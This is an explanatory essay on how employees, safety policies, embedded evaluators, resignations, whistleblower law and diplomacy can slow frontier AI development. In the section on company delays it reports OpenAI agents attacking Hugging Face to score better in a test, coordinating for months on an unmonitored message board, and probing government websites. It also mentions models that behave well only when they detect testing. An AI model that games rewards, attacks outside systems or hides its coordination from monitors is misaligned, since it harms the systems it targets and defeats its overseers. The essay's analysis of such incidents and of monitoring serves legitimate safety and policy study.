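Security engineers can influence the pace of AI development, although debates about slowing it rarely mention them. Amodei gave security as a main reason for Anthropic's six-week delay because he wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Staff who write risk reports have a less direct influence. METR could dispute Anthropic's judgement about its early warning threshold partly because Anthropic's staff had written down their reasoning.

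Board members have the most formal authority, but staff can sometimes reverse their decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Staff could in principle stop a training run the same way, but a similar number would have to agree, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's growth.

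### How a safety policy can lead to a delay

A frontier safety policy commits a company in advance to delaying a model under set conditions, so that nobody has to argue for a delay from scratch just before a launch. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and chooses tests that would reveal it. Staff run the tests on each new model. If the model has the ability, or if staff can't rule it out, the company must add the safeguards set out in the policy. If the safeguards aren't ready, it must hold back the model or stop training it until they are.

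The clearest example comes from OpenAI, whose policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for models that reach its "critical" level. According to 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached this level in cybersecurity, and much of the work on it stopped.

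OpenAI also decides itself whether a model has reached the threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the July attack on Hugging Face might already have crossed it, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Since 2025 the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. That clause protects OpenAI from having to slow down alone, but it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for others.

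Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, but missing a goal would not oblige it to stop. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could also pause whenever it saw fit.

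Kaplan has a point, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives rivals and the public false confidence. The change still weakened the position of safety staff. An evaluator who found a safeguard missing could once insist that the company keep its word, but now has to persuade executives to wait. The change also reduced what California can enforce, since SB 53 holds a company to the policy it has published.

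Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic nevertheless announced its longest known training delay. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice, so the company could also set its length and the conditions for ending it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then move too fast for people to understand or control the results. Nobody yet had a way to slow every company and country together, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

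The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask any company to use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

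The number of signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,224 within about a day and to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter in early August. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of listed staff |
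|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares would probably be higher for researchers alone, since the totals include sales and office staff. Many Meta employees also signed, but no xAI employees did. Many signatories were senior, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so most of their employees risked little by signing. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI if the acceleration became high enough "at some point in the future", which left it free to continue as before.

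People who disagreed about what should happen next also supported the modest request. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter's wording hid the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the risk, but thought that stronger language would have lost it important signatures.

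The AI Daily Brief reports another criticism, that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, partly agreed. In a comment on the letter, he said he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The companies do have one legitimate reason to involve the government, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, named this as an obstacle, though it doesn't prevent a company from delaying its own model.

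### What the companies did next

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter, calling for companies to slow down now. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over the entire internet. He proposed embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators.

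An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would report incidents, examine the training process as well as the finished model, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent, and by November Amodei had written that the work had begun.

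If independent evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had slowed down, its rivals could have the assurance they need to do the same. But Amodei's outline doesn't give the evaluators the power to stop a training run. They also depend on Anthropic for access, and the company can still limit what outsiders learn, as it did by redacting parts of METR's November study.

Altman and Musk were among the company heads who supported Amodei's call, as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, and others reported. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing companies to go faster. The decisions to delay particular models provide better evidence of what the leaders were willing to give up:

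| Date in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Some testing of Astra | Large advances in coding and cybersecurity |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Monitoring, alignment and security had to keep ahead of the risks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | It needed additional safeguards |
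| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

A model trained by reinforcement learning receives rewards for good results on practice tasks, and it can learn to cheat to get them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to do better in a test. *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated for months on a message board that the company was not monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had suitable monitoring tools but did not use them in that test because it underestimated the model. An evaluator who insisted on using them might have prevented the attack.

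During the August pause, OpenAI extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations involving its stronger models, aiming for an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Good monitoring therefore takes some compute away from improving models even after the pause ends.

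OpenAI stopped training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its alignment standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new model.

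Anthropic's November measures went beyond delaying pretraining. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company had also held back new models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it ran more tests. It adopted its 14-day waiting period on a trial basis, and said it would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

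Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. They came mainly from the teams that train models and run them efficiently, and included several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Trask counts about 5,600 employees, so 100 people are under 2% of the company, but they are a larger share of the teams they left. Losing them may slow research more than the pretraining delay, which gains only 2 or 3 days by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

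Outsiders have reason to ask whether Anthropic's delay is real. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the deception. Anthropic admits that smaller research projects will recover some of the lost time. Its embedded evaluators could answer the question by publishing the original training schedule and what the company used the chips for instead.

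### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents best explain OpenAI's decisions to pause. The August pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, and the September pause within hours of the disclosure about government websites. Altman said no single event had been decisive in August, and pointed to a series of research observations showing various degrees of misalignment while the models improved faster than expected. Employees made those observations, so alignment researchers probably influenced that decision through their measurements, whatever effect the letter had.

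The letter's own effect is harder to identify. OpenAI, where about 3% of staff had signed, stopped training twice before Anthropic, where nearly 10% had signed, announced its delay. If signatures had been the main cause, the company with the highest share of signers should have stopped first and most often. Incidents explain the pattern better, although three companies are too few to be sure. Amodei, who had signed the letter himself, said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Staff there may have changed the details of a decision he already favoured.

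Lawsuits explain little of what OpenAI did in August and September. Florida had already sued the company in June, but the eight other states and California sued only after both pauses. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected more suits, which would have given the company a reason to act early. Government pressure more plausibly contributed. According to Nolan's July article, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined the model's abilities. A company that expects such orders may prefer to slow down voluntarily, so that it can choose when and how.

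OpenAI's commercial position gave it reasons not to pause. Its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. Sceptics quoted by 刘 suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell at the time whether they were right.

Anthropic's delay may have cost it less. The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. Investors may have liked the caution, or cared only that existing products stayed on sale. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption also circulated that weekend, so the rise is weak evidence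 that delays are good for business.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

Scientists have restrained their own field before. In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to take DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and he put off the experiment. As combining DNA from different species became easier, more scientists began to worry.

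In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed them as evidence showed the work was safer than many had feared.

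Berg's group had several advantages over today's AI employees. Its members ran their own laboratories, so they could stop the experiments themselves. The field was small, public agencies paid for much of it, and few companies stood to lose money. Competition soon made restraint harder. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it. They destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved alternative.

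The scientists at Asilomar focused on accidents and largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Employees of AI companies would face the same complaint if they agreed among themselves on how fast to develop AI.

The example is most useful for how specific the request was. Berg's letter named the experiments, and everyone knew they would be reconsidered at a meeting within months. The employees' 2026 letter named no experiment to stop. AI researchers could copy Berg by refusing, for example, to work on agents that train their successors without human review until an agreed group had examined the safeguards. Companies could easily replace a few engineers who refused, but not the heads of the relevant teams at three or four firms.

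### Do safety staff slow a company down or speed it up?

Those who favour joining a frontier company argue that it will build its models anyway, so it is better for careful people to work there. They say such people can find faults before release and develop methods that other companies copy. Amodei calls this a race to the top. In his November essay, he says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

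Mowshowitz likes this idea but notes that applicants may praise a practice just to seem a good fit. The larger objection is that a company has to stay near the front of the race for its example to have much influence. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he adds that a company can set an example without leading. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

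Safety research can also speed up development directly. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models less likely to produce harmful text and helped turn them into products, such as ChatGPT, that millions of people wanted. Well-known safety staff can also attract customers and recruits, or help a company persuade lawmakers that it needs no outside control. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some argued the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

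A comment on StanislavKrym's post uses illustrative numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it first, and a 60% chance if a less careful one does. The chance is 60% if the careful company stays out of the race, and 70% on average if it joins and has an even chance of winning. But suppose its presence also makes every company hurry, lowering each figure by 10 points. The average is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50%, or 60%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an extra competitor makes the others hurry, which nobody has measured well.

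The company will usually exist with or without any one employee, so the case for joining depends on the job. Monitoring that can stop a training run makes development safer and may slow it. Protecting models from theft also slows the companies that would have copied them. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is harder to justify on these grounds, since it may reduce accidents but also makes the model more profitable. I think the case for joining is good for the first two kinds of work and weak for the third, unless its results are public and other companies need them.

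### Skills, and signs that a role has no influence

Evaluators and alignment researchers need to be able to write software and to design experiments that could prove them wrong. They also need to notice when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Security work suits people who have defended large computer networks against well-funded attackers. Policy staff and report writers need to turn a technical result into a rule that a manager cannot easily misread. In all of these jobs, earning colleagues' trust before a dispute begins helps, because an executive under pressure is more likely to listen to someone who has not objected to every launch as reckless.

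Timing matters as much as technical skill. A security engineer who explains in June what the next model will need may get it by November, but will probably be told it is too late if they raise the problem the day before training starts. Staff can also prepare less drastic options, such as starting a smaller run or limiting a model to a few internal users, so that managers who receive a warning don't have to choose between doing nothing and cancelling the project.

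Applicants can learn a lot by asking about the team's last serious objection. A useful answer would include which model it concerned, how many days the model was delayed and who made the decision. It is a bad sign if nobody can remember an example, or if the only examples are changes to the wording of a report. Other warning signs are test results that arrive after the launch date is fixed, a safety team that reports to the person responsible for sales, and evaluators who can see only finished models.

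A team may not receive the resources it was promised. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on superintelligence. Less than a year later it dissolved the team, and former members said the company had repeatedly refused their requests for compute. An applicant can ask how much compute a team received last quarter and who could take that compute away.

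Employees can keep a private list of the decisions they tried to change and what happened, without copying confidential documents. If several serious warnings in a year don't affect any launch, training run or budget, the employee is probably adding to the company's credibility without influencing its decisions. Owning shares makes this harder to admit, because an employee who concludes that the company should slow down may lose a lot of money. Some people reduce this pressure by selling shares when they can, or by deciding before they join which broken promise would make them leave.

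## Leaving a company and speaking out

An employee whose warnings change nothing can leave, complain to somebody with more authority or tell the public. News reports often call all such people whistleblowers, but the law protects only those who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. Someone who resigns because they think the whole industry is moving too fast may have no legal protection, even if the resignation gets a lot of attention.

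| Route | How it could slow development | Legal exposure | Usual personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning quietly | The company loses the person's work until it finds a replacement | Low, if the person keeps the company's secrets | Salary, and shares that the person would have earned by staying |
| Resigning publicly | Attention pushes leaders or lawmakers to act, and colleagues may follow | Low for opinions, higher for confidential facts or after signing a promise not to criticise | The same, plus personal attacks and perhaps fewer job offers |
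| Reporting internally | Somebody with the power to delay a model learns of a danger | Usually low | Strained relations, possible retaliation |
| Reporting to an authority | An official investigates and may sue or order changes | Depends on whether the subject and recipient fit the law | Legal bills, a long wait, possible retaliation |
| Leaking | The press or campaigners reveal something the company hid | High: dismissal, a lawsuit, occasionally prosecution | The job, and sometimes the career |

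People can combine these routes. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and explained the move two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton doubts that politicians will restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are building, and wants to show that independent checks are possible.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

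Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024. That week Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superintelligence safety team, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares and released most of them from the promise. Piper had documents, and the remedy was obvious and required little of OpenAI, far less than a demand to stop training a model would.

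In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Only seven gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked companies to drop agreements that stop employees from criticising them, tolerate open criticism and create a way for employees to contact directors, regulators and independent experts anonymously. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

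OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns that October. California's SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it did not include the letter's last demand. Employees can now speak more freely than in early 2024, though there is no public evidence that this has delayed a model.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a seven-post thread on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand them but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit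 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

Coxon told Mills (2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he feared racing would force Anthropic to cut corners, though he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He revealed no secrets and did not accuse the company of any particular violation. He left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Giving up those shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

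Senior colleagues agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger called him "correct", put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a programmer's blog (paddo, 2026).

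By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, which paddo calculates as 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference mainly to circumstances. The attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent successes in mathematics had already made people pay attention. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with *The Wall Street Journal*, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks nobody involved expected such a response. The public barely noticed many earlier resignations, so an attempt to repeat this one may not get the same attention.

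David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, after three and a half years at the company. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He criticised how the company works, and argued that it releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". Those failures grow as models become more capable.

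Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator before starting a reactor, so problems that appear only afterwards count as a failure of the system. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

OpenAI's best-known delays that autumn came in late September, before Robinson's essay, so the essay cannot have caused them. He may have argued for caution while he still worked there, but nobody has shown that his departure delayed a later model.

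### Did Coxon's departure prompt Amodei's essay?

Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) mentions both events in its opening sentence. But Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes that Amodei attributed this to recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face.

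Earlier events support his account. He had signed the employees' letter in July. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in favour of a slower pace on 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread. METR had begun studying Anthropic's internal data in August, so the company was already giving outsiders unusual access before Amodei promised to make it permanent.

Coxon could still have affected the timing, since four days is long enough to write 3,800 words or to finish a draft that might otherwise have waited. After Hubinger's reply, Anthropic also faced the awkward public question of why it was continuing if its own head of alignment science agreed with the man who had quit. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged after the resignation and grew further when company heads called for a slowdown. This attention probably made it easier for rivals to endorse Amodei's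 essay within hours.

Coxon most likely influenced when the essay appeared and how people received it, but had little effect on what Amodei believed. A draft from before 8 September would be good evidence for this. Even if Coxon deserves credit for the whole essay, it brought no immediate delay, and Anthropic did not postpone its next training run until two months later.

### Bengio's appeal to leave

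On 8 October Yoshua Bengio addressed a letter to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits he spent years playing down warnings because he loved his research and did not want to believe it could do harm. He asks employees to consider whether they are making the same mistake.

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He says company heads have often warned of disaster but have not acted as if they had a choice. He rejects the claim that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that it must win because only it would behave morally. He thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely. He also expects regulation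 to come too late. He wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in the outcome because LawZero needs staff, but that does not make his argument wrong.

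Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, made the best case for staying in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He argues that even if a company is rushing and its leaders care little about losing control of their models, about ten worried employees could still put in place precautions that need few resources, such as monitoring what AI agents do. If those employees leave, the company may skip the precautions and build the model anyway. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed people who understood its neglected monitoring tools to extend their use, which fits his argument.

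Lambert disputes a premise of the appeal, that self-improving AI is close to escaping human control. He expects human bottlenecks and weaknesses in AI's intuition and creativity to limit what self-improvement can achieve. If he is right, employees have more time to change their companies from within. Safety work would still be necessary, because he takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously.

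The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Bengio's case is strong for someone who worries about extinction while designing better training methods, because that work speeds up what the person fears, but it is much weaker for someone whose evidence has recently delayed a model. Benton's move to METR is a third option, since an evaluator there can examine several companies without depending on one of them for a salary.

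### When leaving slows development

The work lost when one researcher resigns slows a company very little. Suppose 500 researchers contribute equally to a company's models, and replacing one with someone just as good takes 90 days. The company loses 1/500 of 90 days' progress, or about four hours. If 50 researchers left together, it would lose nine days. The loss would be larger for someone with rare skills, and smaller if the company has too little computing power to run all its researchers' experiments. It also shrinks as AI takes over more of the research.

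Where the person works next can matter more than this delay. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Someone who leaves one frontier company for another mostly continues the same work there. A safety researcher's departure may even speed up the next launch if nobody else raises the same objections.

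A group can do more by threatening to leave than by leaving. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when their threat to quit forced the board to reinstate Altman. Nolan describes Coxon as calling on colleagues to follow his lead, but in the words quoted, Coxon asks them to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Like a refusal modelled on Berg's moratorium, the threat would be most effective if it came from team heads at several companies, who would need to trust one another to keep the promise.

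For most people, leaving can slow development only by changing what others do. The person leaving has to reveal something new or show unusual conviction, and has to reach people who can delay a model. A specific request also helps, because leaders can agree with a general warning and carry on, as Anthropic's leaders largely did in the first days after Coxon left.

### What the law protects

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
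|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government bodies, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
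| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public |
| US securities law | Employees of listed companies, and employees elsewhere who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading investors, and other breaches of securities law | The SEC; at listed companies also managers, other federal agencies and Congress |
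| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI | Federal officials, Congress or managers |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must let the employees the law covers report such risks anonymously and must send them monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees.

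The act would probably not have protected Coxon, because he trained models rather than assessing their risks, his warning was general, and he gave it to the public. Robinson's job fits the act better, but *The Atlantic* is not one of its permitted recipients. California's general law covers both jobs but requires a suspected breach of the law, and racing towards superintelligence is not illegal.

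The European rules are the broadest on who may speak and to whom. A worker who goes public keeps the protection if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Since November 2025 the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous online reporting channel. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

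When Anthropic sold shares to the public, its employees gained the protections that US law gives staff of listed companies. These would cover an employee who reported the company for hiding a serious safety failure from investors. But securities law does little for an employee who objects to the danger itself, because a company that honestly tells investors its technology could be catastrophic has not deceived them. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap by protecting employees who report dangers even when the company has broken no existing law.

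A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups.

Employees can lose their jobs for sharing confidential information with people who study AI safety, even if they mean well. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing such information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what they had shared or with whom, so outsiders cannot judge whether the disclosure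 served the public.

### A sequence for someone deciding

1. Write down, in one sentence each, what is wrong, how the evidence shows it, and who could fix it. A vague worry about speed suits a public resignation better than a report to an authority.
2. Talk to a lawyer who represents whistleblowers before resigning, signing anything or telling colleagues. Use a personal phone or computer, because the employer may monitor its own. Groups such as Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and the AI Whistleblower Initiative can help to find legal support.
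3. Keep dated notes of who knew about the problem, when they learned of it and what they did. The lawyer can advise which documents the employee may lawfully keep. It is often enough to record where a document is stored, so that an investigator can demand it.
4. Report internally first if that is safe, and ask for a written answer by a set date. The report may solve the problem, and it shows later that the company knew. If a manager might destroy evidence, the lawyer may recommend going straight to an authority.
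5. Match the recipient to the complaint: California's attorney general for a catastrophic risk, the SEC for deceived investors, the AI Office for a breach of European rules. Legislators can use an account of how a company makes decisions even if it broke no law. The press suits someone who wants to express an opinion and has no confidential facts to reveal.
6. Choose a date, if possible before the company decides to train or launch the model, and check when shares vest and when legal deadlines expire. At a listed company, for example, an employee has 180 days to file a federal complaint about retaliation for reporting fraud.
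7. Separate what the person saw from what they fear, and ask for one action that a reader could later check. Then prepare for attention. Coxon faced personal attacks over his background and his account, according to Lambert.

The worst mistakes are hard to undo. Someone who copies thousands of files gives the company a reason to focus attention on the theft instead of the person's concerns. Someone who signs a severance agreement in a hurry may accept money in return for a promise not to criticise the company. Someone who resigns before making a report can lose access to evidence, and possibly their protection under SB 53, which refers to employees.

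People often overestimate how anonymous they are. If only six people attended a meeting, a detail from it may identify the source even without a name. Exaggerating to get attention also makes it easier for the company to dispute the exaggerated claim and ignore the rest.

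## Negotiating limits between countries: official diplomacy and unofficial talks

Campaigns, laws and resignations in the United States can restrain American companies, but Chinese companies answer to the Chinese government. People who think AI safety work needs many more years therefore need the two governments to agree on a limit. Neither government will restrict such a valuable technology after one meeting, so diplomats work towards a limit in stages.

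### From a shared fear to an enforced limit

Officials and scientists first have to agree on what the danger is. Leaders can then declare a principle, and governments can use a reporting channel to warn each other about accidents. A verified agreement, such as the one MIRI drafted, sets a limit and specifies how each side may check it. Enforcement determines what happens to a country that breaks the agreement.

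| Stage | Nuclear example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect tests | Partial: both governments want people to control AI, but they have no common definition of a severe risk |
| Declaration | Reagan and Gorbachev stated in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war | Made for nuclear weapons in 2024 |
| Reporting channel | The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 | Agreed in September 2026, with no published rules |
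| Verified agreement | The 1987 missile treaty, with inspectors at each other's sites | None, and no public negotiations |
| Enforcement | UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 | None |

Countries can work on several stages at once, and a crisis can speed them up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. Only the last two stages would slow AI development, so a declaration or a hotline helps if it makes a later limit easier to negotiate.

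### US–China contacts up to December 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes their different approaches. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, seemed to want a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks.

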